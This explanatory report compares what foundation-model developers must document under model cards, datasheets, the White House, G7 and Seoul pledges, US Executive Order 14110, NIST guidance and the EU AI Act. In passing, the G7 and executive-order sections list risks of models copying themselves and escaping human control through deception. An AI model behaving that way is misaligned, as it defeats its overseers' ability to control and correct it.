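# What foundation-model developers must document and disclose: the major policy frameworks compared

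## What documentation of a foundation model is, and how rules about it can be compared

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Since 2023, governments and international bodies have asked developers to document their models, training data and safety work, and to share that documentation with others. Some of these requests are voluntary pledges, and others are now law. Comparing them requires some specific terms, most of which are older than the laws.

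### Why a foundation model is hard to regulate as a product

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). One of its examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which did a passable job on a wide range of tasks, including many it was not explicitly trained to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) identifies two features a regulator could look for, breadth of training data and range of uses. A collection of weather records is too narrow to count as broad data, and a model that only generates music has too few uses. The paper also describes breadth as "hard to define precisely". EU law has a near-equivalent term, "general-purpose AI model".

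Product safety law usually starts from a product's intended use. A regulator knows what a smoke alarm is for and can write a test for it. Howell and Ifayemi, in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, explain why this approach is hard to apply to foundation models. The same model can be used in many sectors. Nobody can fully explain how the most capable models reach their outputs, and these models sometimes show abilities that their developers did not expect. The training data is also so large that it is hard to describe usefully.

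A company that builds a product on someone else's foundation model is a downstream provider. It may train the model further on its own data, put it inside a medical records system and sell that system to hospitals. It is responsible for the safety and legality of its product, but it knows only what the developer has chosen or been required to disclose about the underlying model.

Documentation is the information a developer records for readers outside its own team. Transparency means making that documentation available to a named audience, which may be the public or only a regulator that receives it confidentially.

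### Model cards and datasheets

Two research templates from 2018 shaped most of what came later. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) responded to a series of commercial systems, including face recognition, whose errors came to light only after release, when the people affected complained. It proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one or two pages with nine sections, and included a completed example for a small model that detects smiles in photographs.

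| Section of the card | What the developer writes | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Uses and users in mind; uses to avoid | Fun applications, such as cartoon smiles on photos; unsuitable for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may change performance | Results by age and gender; skin type relevant, but the test data has no labels for it |
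| Metrics | Error measures and decision thresholds | Four error rates, including false positives and false negatives |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reason for choosing them | The test portion of CelebA, a set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same detail, where possible | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates for older men, younger women and so on |
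| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Faces of public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No results by race or skin type |

The breakdown by group is the most important part of the card because it shows errors that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. When the detector marked an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. It also missed many real smiles among men as a whole.

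Mitchell and colleagues let developers leave some details out of a model card. They warned in their template that the training-data section "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not want the card to make developers reveal proprietary training techniques. Their second example card, for a model that scores how toxic a comment is, lists the training data as proprietary. They also admitted that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They suggested outside audits as a complement.

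A datasheet documents a dataset, as a model card documents a model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. Its questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. One example datasheet covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face-recognition dataset of 13,233 images of 5,749 people, 77.5% of them male and 83.5% White. The collection process section includes a question about whether these people consented to the use of their data. The answer is "No", with the explanation that the pictures had already appeared in news sources. The answer to whether anyone notified them is "Unknown".

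Gebru and colleagues tested their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, and the lessons apply to anyone drafting a mandatory form. Teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. Outside lawyers then led the researchers to stop asking directly whether a dataset complied with the law and to ask for the underlying facts instead.

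Both templates spread widely. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each and notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, has adopted model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises organisations not to add a training dataset to their registers unless it has a datasheet. However, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of over 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven in quality and often lacking.

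Neither template fits a foundation model very well. The smile detector's intended uses take up a few lines, but nobody can list all the uses of a general language model. A datasheet can include the number and source of 13,233 photographs, but this information is much harder to provide when the dataset is a large part of the web. Neither template has a dedicated section for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, the main concern of several later laws.

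### Three audiences, and the reasons for keeping quiet

Documentation of a foundation model has three main audiences: the public, regulators and downstream providers.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that policy should favour publication in many cases, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a technology's harms and governments have limited resources for looking. A regulator needs to know enough about a developer's conduct to judge whether the safety work is adequate and where to focus enforcement. It can also receive material that would be risky to publish. A downstream provider needs information such as test results, known limits and licence terms, as well as notice when the model changes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) singles out change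 logs as a way to help providers keep up with frequent updates.

Smith and colleagues found that current practice serves these readers unevenly. They surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers. Only 32% of the end-users knew of model cards, against 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers. Among end-users, 28% said current transparency practices reflected their needs "very well", compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The researchers recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts, so the figures for that group may be higher than for policymakers in general. When the scenario changed from a low-stakes query to a health question, the share of end-users who put usage limits among the three most useful features rose from 12% to 44%. Model cards record usage limits under intended use, so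 much of what these end-users wanted may already exist in documents that most of them don't know about.

Developers have reasons to withhold information. Rivals could learn from a description of training methods, and a list of data sources could lead to a copyright suit. Details of how a company protects its model weights (the file of learned parameters that is, in effect, the model) could help someone steal them, and a precise account of a flaw could help an attacker exploit it. Training data and usage records may also contain personal information.

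Bommasani and colleagues accept that these conflicts are real but think few of them limit disclosure yet, because the industry discloses so little that it could disclose much more with almost no downside. Developers can publish what their competitors already know, give commercial secrets to a government that stores them safely, and report a vulnerability first to those able to fix it. Most of the information policymakers want contains no personal data. This argument works better for safety practices than for training data, because a developer that fears a copyright suit has a motive to stay quiet about its sources even if every competitor uses the same ones.

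One compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings broadly but detailed threat scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. Some wanted legal protection for companies that disclose, since a company that expects to be punished for reporting a risk has good reason to hide it.

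### Training compute

Universities and small firms train models too, and lawmakers who want to reach only the most powerful models need somewhere to draw a line. Most have drawn it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. One such operation is a FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, stress that this is a total and not a speed, and give an example. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running for a week performs

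312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is about what 10,000 of these chips would do in twenty weeks at full speed, which real training runs do not reach. Current legal thresholds are of similar magnitude, at 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in American state laws.

Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute as the measure, first because models trained with more compute tend to make fewer errors and to be more capable. More capable models offer more scope for misuse and attract more reliance. Training compute is also easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, long before anyone can test the finished model or count its users. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also excludes small firms.

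Compute thresholds have serious weaknesses, and some have grown since 2024. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so stronger models can fall below a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, rising budgets push more models above it. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 operations. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario and 80 in the high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Developers can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, a stage called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

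The definition of training compute is also disputed. Heim and Koessler would leave out the further training that follows the main run because it was usually around 1% of the total, while a recital of the EU's AI Act includes it. Cloud companies could in principle confirm a developer's figure, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on what developers report and have no independent technical means of checking it. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, but its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025, it had 22 models that it could not confidently place below 10^25.

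Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of the models themselves should determine which precautions to require. Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic about compute as a measure but reach much the same conclusion.

### Five questions for any framework

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) compared six government policies, recording whether each was voluntary or mandatory and which organisations it covered. Five questions allow a fuller comparison.

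1. Who is covered? A rule may depend on compute, revenue, place of business or an official's decision. It also matters who applies the test. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies judged for themselves whether they were in scope, and hardly any reported.
2. What must the developer write? The answer can be anything from "meaningful information" to a form with set fields.
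3. Who may read it?
4. When is it due? Possible moments include the start of training, the release of a model, a significant change and an accident. The toxicity model in Mitchell and colleagues' second specimen shows why updates matter: its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", its fifth did far better, and a card for one would mislead a user of the other.
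5. What follows from a failure? *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that disclosure achieves little unless readers can act on it, someone enforces it and it gives developers a reason to behave differently.

The model card is an easy first example. It applies to anyone who releases a model, it has nine sections, and anyone can read it. It is due at release and again with each new version, but developers face no penalty for not writing one.

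### Degrees of interoperability

Comparing two frameworks on these questions shows how well they fit together. Howell and Ifayemi call this interoperability and treat it as a spectrum. At one end, the requirements are identical, and one document satisfies both frameworks. At the other end, they contradict each other, as they would if one government ordered a developer to publish a test result that another forbade it to reveal. Requirements in the middle can both be met with extra work. For example, two regulators may want the same facts about training data under different headings and on different dates, or each may require its own round of tests.

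Howell and Ifayemi expected most of the real difficulties to fall in that middle range. They did not think identical rules were a reasonable aim, since countries have legitimate reasons to regulate differently. They also warned against reaching agreement by settling for the lowest common denominator, because two frameworks can be fully interoperable even if both require almost nothing.

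## Voluntary pledges and the first comparisons, 2023 to 2024

Governments first asked for documentation of foundation models mainly through voluntary texts. Companies made one set of commitments to the White House and another at a summit in Seoul, the G7 wrote a code of conduct, and the US standards agency published guidance on managing risk. Only a presidential order legally bound developers, and it lasted less than fifteen months. None of these texts specified in much detail what the documentation should contain. In 2024 two groups of researchers compared them and asked what would happen once governments added that detail.

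### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Most of the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concern conduct, such as guarding model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and marking AI-generated images. The sixth is about documentation. Each company promised to publish a report with every significant new model in scope, covering:

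- the safety evaluations it had run, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly publish them;
- limits in performance that affect which uses are appropriate;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave (also called red-teaming).

The companies also agreed to describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports. They did not promise to disclose anything about training data, compute or energy use.

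The commitment covered only generative models more powerful overall than any already released, so it excluded the models the public was using in July 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The text contains no test for "more powerful", so each company had to judge whether its next model counted. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, signed in September 2023. According to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, their version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model, so even a company well behind the frontier would have something to report.

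Nobody was responsible for checking the reports, and a company that published none faced no penalty. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. They did not specify whose regulations would count, so it is unclear whether later laws in Europe and the American states have ended the commitments. The wording has stayed in use because other governments copied it.

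### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, were the first to do so. In October 2023 they published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a list of eleven actions for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". Under the third action, developers should publish a transparency report with each significant release. The four suggested contents of the report closely follow the White House list, but the G7 added evaluations of risks to human rights. They also wanted developers to keep the reports up to date and clear enough for users and deployers (organisations that put a system into operation) to interpret a model's output.

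The Code refers to several other documents as well.

| Document | Content in the Code | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Measures for testing and reducing risks, regularly updated | Not specified |
| Transparency report | "Meaningful information" on evaluations, limits, societal effects and red-teaming | The public, with deployers and users in mind |
| Instructions for use | Not described | Deployers and users |
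| Incident records | "Appropriate documentation" of reported incidents | Not specified |
| Governance and risk policies | How the organisation finds, assesses and addresses risks; privacy policies | Not specified, though organisations should disclose them |

The Code is more specific about which risks to test for. Its list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction of harm that could affect an entire city. It is much weaker on training data, because a developer could follow the Code closely and publish nothing about its data sources. Developers should "seek to enable traceability" of datasets, and transparency is one of several data measures that "could" be appropriate.

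The Code was easy to accept but hard to apply, partly because organisations were meant to follow it in proportion to the risks but had no scale for measuring them, and partly because the G7 expressly allowed jurisdictions to implement the actions in different ways.

G7 ministers endorsed the Code on 1 December 2023 as part of a wider package. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* calls the package the first of its kind agreed by G7 leaders. By the autumn of 2024, a supporting group had grown to 52 countries and the EU. Companies had signed the White House commitments but did not sign the Code, so at first nobody could tell which companies were following it.

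The G7 had promised to develop monitoring tools, and gave the work to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on the application of Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* dates the OECD's public consultation to 22 July 2024. The OECD opened the full reporting scheme in February 2025, and about twenty organisations filed in the first round, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. Filing is voluntary. Participants answer a common questionnaire in their own words, so readers can compare companies' answers under the same headings. However, participants do not have to run the same tests or report the same measures, so readers cannot compare their safety work precisely.

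### The duty to report to the US government

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in the same month that the G7 published its Code. The order contained more than 150 instructions, nearly all of them to federal agencies, but one created a duty for developers. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring ongoing reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so.

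According to a chart by another law firm, Brownstein, companies had to report on current or planned training and development and on who owned and held the model weights. They also had to report their cybersecurity protections and red-teaming results.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model began with size and breadth. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

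1. making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. finding and exploiting software flaws automatically against many targets;
3. escaping human control through deception.

A company cannot easily tell in advance whether a planned model will have such abilities. The order therefore set initial thresholds that were easier to apply: more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Many organisations could reach the lower figure, which takes roughly 530 Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed for a week. The Commerce Department could change both numbers. Covington expected that the duty would not apply to most AI systems at first, but warned that officials could widen it by changing the thresholds.

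The information went only to the government. Researchers, customers and the public had no right to see any of it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 operations, came out the following month. On those estimates, the duty ended before it could apply to any general-purpose model in public use. It could still have reached models in training, because it covered plans and work in progress. Trump's Order 14409, issued in 2026, created a category of "covered frontier models" and relies on voluntary oversight of them, without licences or approval before release.

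### NIST's guidance

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework contains advice for organisations on managing AI risks internally, and it applies to AI systems of every kind. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which the Biden order had commissioned, to adapt the advice to generative foundation models.

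Howell and Ifayemi compare the Framework to a management standard. NIST advises organisations to record their internal policies and the risks they have identified. It also recommends documenting the test sets, metrics and tools they use to evaluate a system, how well those metrics work, and what they find about the system's security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. The Profile adds incident reporting and reports on the steps taken to update a generative system.

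This list covers more subjects than any of the voluntary pledges, but NIST left the most contentious choices open. It did not specify which tests or metrics to use, which documents an organisation should produce, or who should receive them. A company could follow the guidance thoroughly and keep useful internal records without showing them to anyone outside.

The guidance is voluntary, although Howell and Ifayemi expected federal purchasing rules to give it some practical force. The revocation of Order 14110 cancelled the instruction to produce the Profile but did not withdraw the Profile or the Framework, so organisations can still use both.

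### The Seoul commitments

The White House and G7 texts mostly concerned documents about a particular model. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, added a document about the company. The first sixteen companies to sign included Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Those that had not already published a safety framework promised to do so. A safety framework is a written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks across a company's models. The deadline for publishing it was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

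The companies agreed to be open about the level of risk they would treat as unacceptable, how they would try to stay below it and what they would do if a model reached it. They also agreed to disclose their risk assessments, their evaluation results and the effectiveness of their safeguards, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Once a company has published its limit, outsiders can check its conduct against that limit. But each company chose its own limit and way of measuring risk, and the commitments did not prescribe a format for the policy.

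More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The safety framework became the most durable idea in the commitments, and several later laws require a version of it.

The signatories in Seoul also promised to report publicly on their models' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The White House commitments and the Hiroshima Code both contain this phrase. Much of the early agreement between frameworks came from borrowing wording in this way.

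### Six policies against 100 indicators

In February 2024, Rishi Bommasani and seven other researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton published *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, the first systematic assessment of how much these measures added up to. They wanted developers to publish regular reports with fixed contents, and they checked how much of those contents governments already asked for.

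The comparison used the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose. Each indicator covers a narrow item, such as the size of the training data or whether the developer describes the model's risks. Thirty-two indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour, compute and methods), 33 cover the model itself, and 35 cover its distribution and use.

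The researchers applied the indicators to the White House commitments, the Hiroshima Code, the executive order and the EU AI Act, which had been agreed but not yet published. They also applied them to a Canadian code and a US bill. Canada's voluntary code of September 2023 had 22 signatories and covered firms that develop or operate general-purpose generative systems. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have had the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for models with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs.

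One person read each policy and counted an indicator as covered if the policy dealt with the same subject, addressed foundation-model developers and explicitly required them to share the information. When in doubt, the reader did not count the indicator.

| Policy | Who receives the information | Inputs (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Distribution and use (of 35) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
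| EU AI Act | Public, firms, government | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US transparency bill | Public | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| Hiroshima Code | Public | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canada's code | Public, firms | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments | Public | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| US executive order | Government | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The totals average almost 14, although the paper's text gives the average as 10. Fifty-seven of the 100 indicators appeared in none of the six policies, including everything about the workers who prepare training data. Governments mostly asked for descriptions of a model's limits and safeguards, and for evaluations of how people might misuse it. Each of these requests appeared in five of the six policies. Governments seldom asked about inputs, and their most common request of that kind, for data sources, appeared in the EU Act, the American bill and Canada's code.

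The policies also overlap when compared indicator by indicator. All seven White House items are among the Hiroshima Code's twelve, and ten of those twelve are also in the EU Act. A developer that had prepared its documents for the EU Act would already have had most of what the Hiroshima Code called for.

The researchers' second complaint was that the voluntary texts were vague. In one of their examples, Google had published Gemini's score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, next to GPT-4's. Gemini had received 32 worked examples and a prompt to reason step by step, while GPT-4 had received five examples and no such prompt, so the scores were not comparable. A developer could still have included both in a transparency report as "evaluation results", because the texts specified only the subject and left the developer to choose the most flattering method.

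Social media offered a precedent. Platforms began to publish transparency reports voluntarily in 2010, and 88 technology companies had done so by 2021, but new voluntary reporting from major platforms then fell steeply. Each platform had picked its own statistics, so readers could rarely compare them. The EU's Digital Services Act later required large platforms to report specific figures, including the languages their content moderators speak. X's first report under that law showed more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English and at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch and several others. X would probably not have disclosed these numbers if the law had required only "meaningful information" about moderation.

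The researchers therefore proposed that developers regularly report on all 100 indicators. A developer withholding information would still include the relevant field and, where possible, explain why it was withheld. They argued that reporting this way would also cut costs because one report could serve several governments.

Their totals are a rough measure. A policy earns the same credit for a passing request as for a detailed one, and all 100 indicators count equally, so readers can infer little from the score about how useful a policy's disclosures would be. A single reader scored the policies, and nobody checked those judgements against a second reader's. The indicators also omit things that governments did ask for, such as Canada's database of reported incidents and the EU's request for a model's release date. Much of the information behind the EU Act's score of 30 goes only to regulators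 or to companies that build on the model.

### Eight frameworks side by side

Howell and Ifayemi published their study in October 2024, after the EU AI Act had become law and five months after the Seoul commitments. They focused more on whether a developer could comply with several frameworks at once, whereas Bommasani's team had counted subjects. They read the texts, consulted experts from companies, universities and civil society, and tested their early conclusions in an online workshop. They recorded, without giving scores, which documents each framework called for and at what stage of a model's life, which models it covered and whether it was binding.

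| Framework | Legal force | Coverage | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Voluntary | All AI systems | "Meaningful information" on how systems work; traceability of data and decisions |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | Binding on states that join, with no direct duties for developers | AI systems generally | Records of risks and safeguards, under national law |
| Hiroshima Code | Voluntary | The most advanced systems | Technical documentation, transparency reports, instructions for use, incident records |
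| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | Public reporting on capabilities, limits, risk thresholds and safeguards |
| EU AI Act | Binding | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Technical documentation, documents for downstream providers, public training-data summary, incident reports |
| US executive order | Partly binding | Dual-use foundation models | Reports to the Commerce Department |
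| NIST guidance | Voluntary | AI systems, with a Profile for generative models | Records of policies, tests and risks |
| UK white paper | Voluntary guidance for existing regulators | AI systems generally | Records of key decisions |

Only the two binding frameworks required developers to notify anyone before release: the EU Act for models with systemic risk, and the American executive order for dual-use models. The voluntary frameworks focused on release itself, when companies are publishing material about their models anyway. The EU Act, the NIST guidance and the Hiroshima Code all dealt with incidents after release, but the executive order did not.

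The Hiroshima Code scored zero on inputs in the first study, but Howell and Ifayemi list it among the frameworks that call for documentation of datasets. The two findings are compatible because the studies counted different things. The G7 wanted developers to keep track of their datasets internally, which is a form of documentation, but did not require them to show those records to anyone.

### Why the frameworks did not yet conflict

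Howell and Ifayemi looked for conflicts between the frameworks and found no significant ones. The frameworks agreed on the subjects a developer should document: the model's design, training data, capabilities, tests and their results, and appropriate uses. They often named the same documents too, most commonly technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets and incident reports.

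The frameworks agreed because they specified so little. Most gave hardly any detail about what these documents should contain, and none prescribed a form. Any reasonable account of a model's limits would count as "meaningful information", so a developer could write one account and use it everywhere. If one government then asked developers to break down their training data by language and another asked for a breakdown by website, each developer would need two analyses, and readers could no longer compare a model documented for one government with a model documented for the other.

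Governments were about to add this sort of detail. The EU was preparing a code of practice and a template for training data, NIST was working on documentation with a consortium of outside organisations, and the G7 had promised to revise the Hiroshima Code. Howell and Ifayemi warned that without coordination the result could be an "incoherent patchwork of frameworks".

Vague disclosure requirements were compatible with one another, but they gave regulators, researchers and downstream providers little of the information they needed, so advising governments to stay vague would not have solved the problem. More detailed requirements would make the documents more useful but could also conflict. Whether a patchwork of conflicting requirements emerged would depend on who wrote the details and whether they worked together.

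If disclosure rules differed between markets, large developers could pay for separate compliance work in each, but small firms would find this harder. Downstream providers would struggle to compare an American model with a European one if each came with different documents. Inconsistent rules could also encourage developers to favour countries with weaker requirements.

### Four risks

The study sets out four risks, each of which it also treats as an opportunity.

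One possibility was that the two frameworks with the most developed lists of documents, the EU AI Act and the Hiroshima Code, would diverge as they grew. Both call for technical documentation and for information for downstream developers. But the Act requires a public summary of training data, while the Code does not require developers to make their dataset records public. The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities, whereas the Code only encourages them to keep records. A developer can comply with both by following the stricter text, which would not be possible if the two contradicted each other, for example by requiring incompatible templates.

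Binding and voluntary frameworks could also diverge. In October 2024, only the EU Act and the executive order placed binding duties on developers, and only the Act did so in detail. Howell and Ifayemi expected most international frameworks to remain voluntary but wanted them aligned with the binding ones, partly because governments often model later laws on voluntary texts.

Third, many bodies wanted to write the missing guidance. The more of them that drafted detailed requirements, the more likely those requirements were to differ.

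The last of the four risks, and the only one involving a possible direct contradiction between requirements, came from laws that are not specific to AI. Some of the experts consulted thought that a duty to document personal data in a training set could conflict with privacy rules that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible. Others raised similar worries about copyright. The experts disagreed about how serious these problems were, and Howell and Ifayemi did not study the laws themselves.

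### What the study recommended

Howell and Ifayemi's first recommendation was that governments agree on which models to cover. The American threshold of 10^26 operations was ten times the EU's 10^25, but the definitions behind the thresholds mattered more. The American definition centred on threats to security, the economy and public health, while the EU's "systemic risk" also covered effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole. If each government later adjusted its threshold to fit its own definition, the thresholds could move further apart. The voluntary texts covered the "most advanced" models without making clear whether this meant the most advanced in 2023 or at any given time.

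Howell and Ifayemi also proposed aligning the Hiroshima Code with the EU's planned code of practice. Canada, which would chair the G7 in 2025 while the EU was still drafting, could use the year to add detail to the Hiroshima Code on thresholds, risks and the contents of each document. They suggested that the Hiroshima Code might one day serve as a code of practice under EU law. They wanted the EU's drafters, in turn, to take account of the documents that other frameworks already required.

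Another route was through international standards bodies, which have long helped to align product rules across borders. The experts consulted strongly favoured using technical standards for documentation, especially of datasets. Howell and Ifayemi agreed but saw obstacles. Standards bodies work slowly, charge membership fees and keep their texts behind paywalls, so civil society groups and poorer countries find it hard to take part. Standards also need scientific agreement, which does not yet exist for many risks of foundation models. European standards might diverge from international ones because a company that meets them is presumed to comply with the AI Act, so the standards must fit the Act's definitions.

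The remaining proposals concerned shared research and the new government institutes that test AI models for safety. If these institutes came to trust each other's evaluations, a developer might not have to repeat tests in every country, even where the laws differed. The institutes would need to agree on methods and have proper access to the models. The British and American institutes needed developers' consent for access, while the EU's AI Office would have legal powers to demand it.

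Howell and Ifayemi warned against settling for a lowest common denominator. They wanted governments to establish a good baseline first and then align their frameworks around it. Their results support this approach. The frameworks of 2024 were already compatible, mainly because they required so little.

This advice is hard to reconcile with another of their principles, to start early, before incompatible rules become entrenched. They acknowledged that nobody had yet agreed on what good documentation of a foundation model looks like. A government that waited for agreement might find that its neighbours had already passed detailed laws, but moving at once risked aligning with a weak standard. The proposal to develop the Hiroshima Code and the EU code together was an attempt to follow both principles at once, and it depended on two separate groups of governments keeping to the same timetable.

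### Limits of the study

Howell and Ifayemi acknowledged that their selection was far from complete and probably reflected the priorities of the Global North. The national and regional frameworks came from the United States, the EU and Britain, and the international ones mostly from bodies in which wealthy countries have the most influence. The selection left out the laws of individual American states and China's rules on generative AI, although China is home to major developers. Because the study examined whether rules would fragment, omitting some of the places most likely to write their own was bound to make it understate that risk.

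The study also covered only the frameworks' texts, not how companies applied them. It did not check a real model's documentation against all eight frameworks, which would have tested more directly whether one set of documents could satisfy them all. The experts consulted reported that companies' documentation practices varied widely, even though the texts were broadly consistent.

Executive Order 14110, one of the eight frameworks, was revoked three months after the study appeared. That left the EU AI Act as the only one with binding documentation duties for foundation-model developers.

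## The European Union fills in the detail, 2024 to 2026

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its lists of what developers of general-purpose models must document run to about two pages, and most entries are a single line, such as "the architecture and number of parameters". Over the following year, the Commission and a group of outside experts turned those lines into forms, deadlines and procedures.

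EU law calls the developer a provider. The term covers any company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed for it, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. It applies even if the company has no office in Europe or supplies the model for free.

### The Act, its annexes and the guidelines

The text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives every provider four duties:

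1. keep technical documentation, including the results of evaluations, and hand it over when the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority asks for it;
2. give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties;
3. adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the training content on an official template.

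Only the training-content summary has to reach the public.

*Annex XI* sets the minimum contents of the documentation for authorities, and *Annex XII* does the same for downstream providers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, hosts copies of both. The lists overlap a good deal, and both include the model's intended tasks, licence, architecture and number of parameters, along with the type and origin of its training data. Annex XI also covers how the provider trained the model, why it made its main design choices, how much data, compute and energy it used, and how it looked for bias and unsuitable data. Only Annex XII covers certain practical details, such as the maximum length of an input.

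A stricter tier covers models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the current text, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this tier, and the Commission can designate others. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the tier unless the Commission agrees.

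The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. For these models, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluations and their results, any red-teaming, and how the software around the model fits together.

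The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which leaves the lower boundary vague. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission set a threshold of 10^23 operations in its July 2025 guidelines and also considers whether the model can generate content such as text or images. The compute threshold is one hundredth of the one for systemic risk, so the basic duties apply to many companies far from the frontier.

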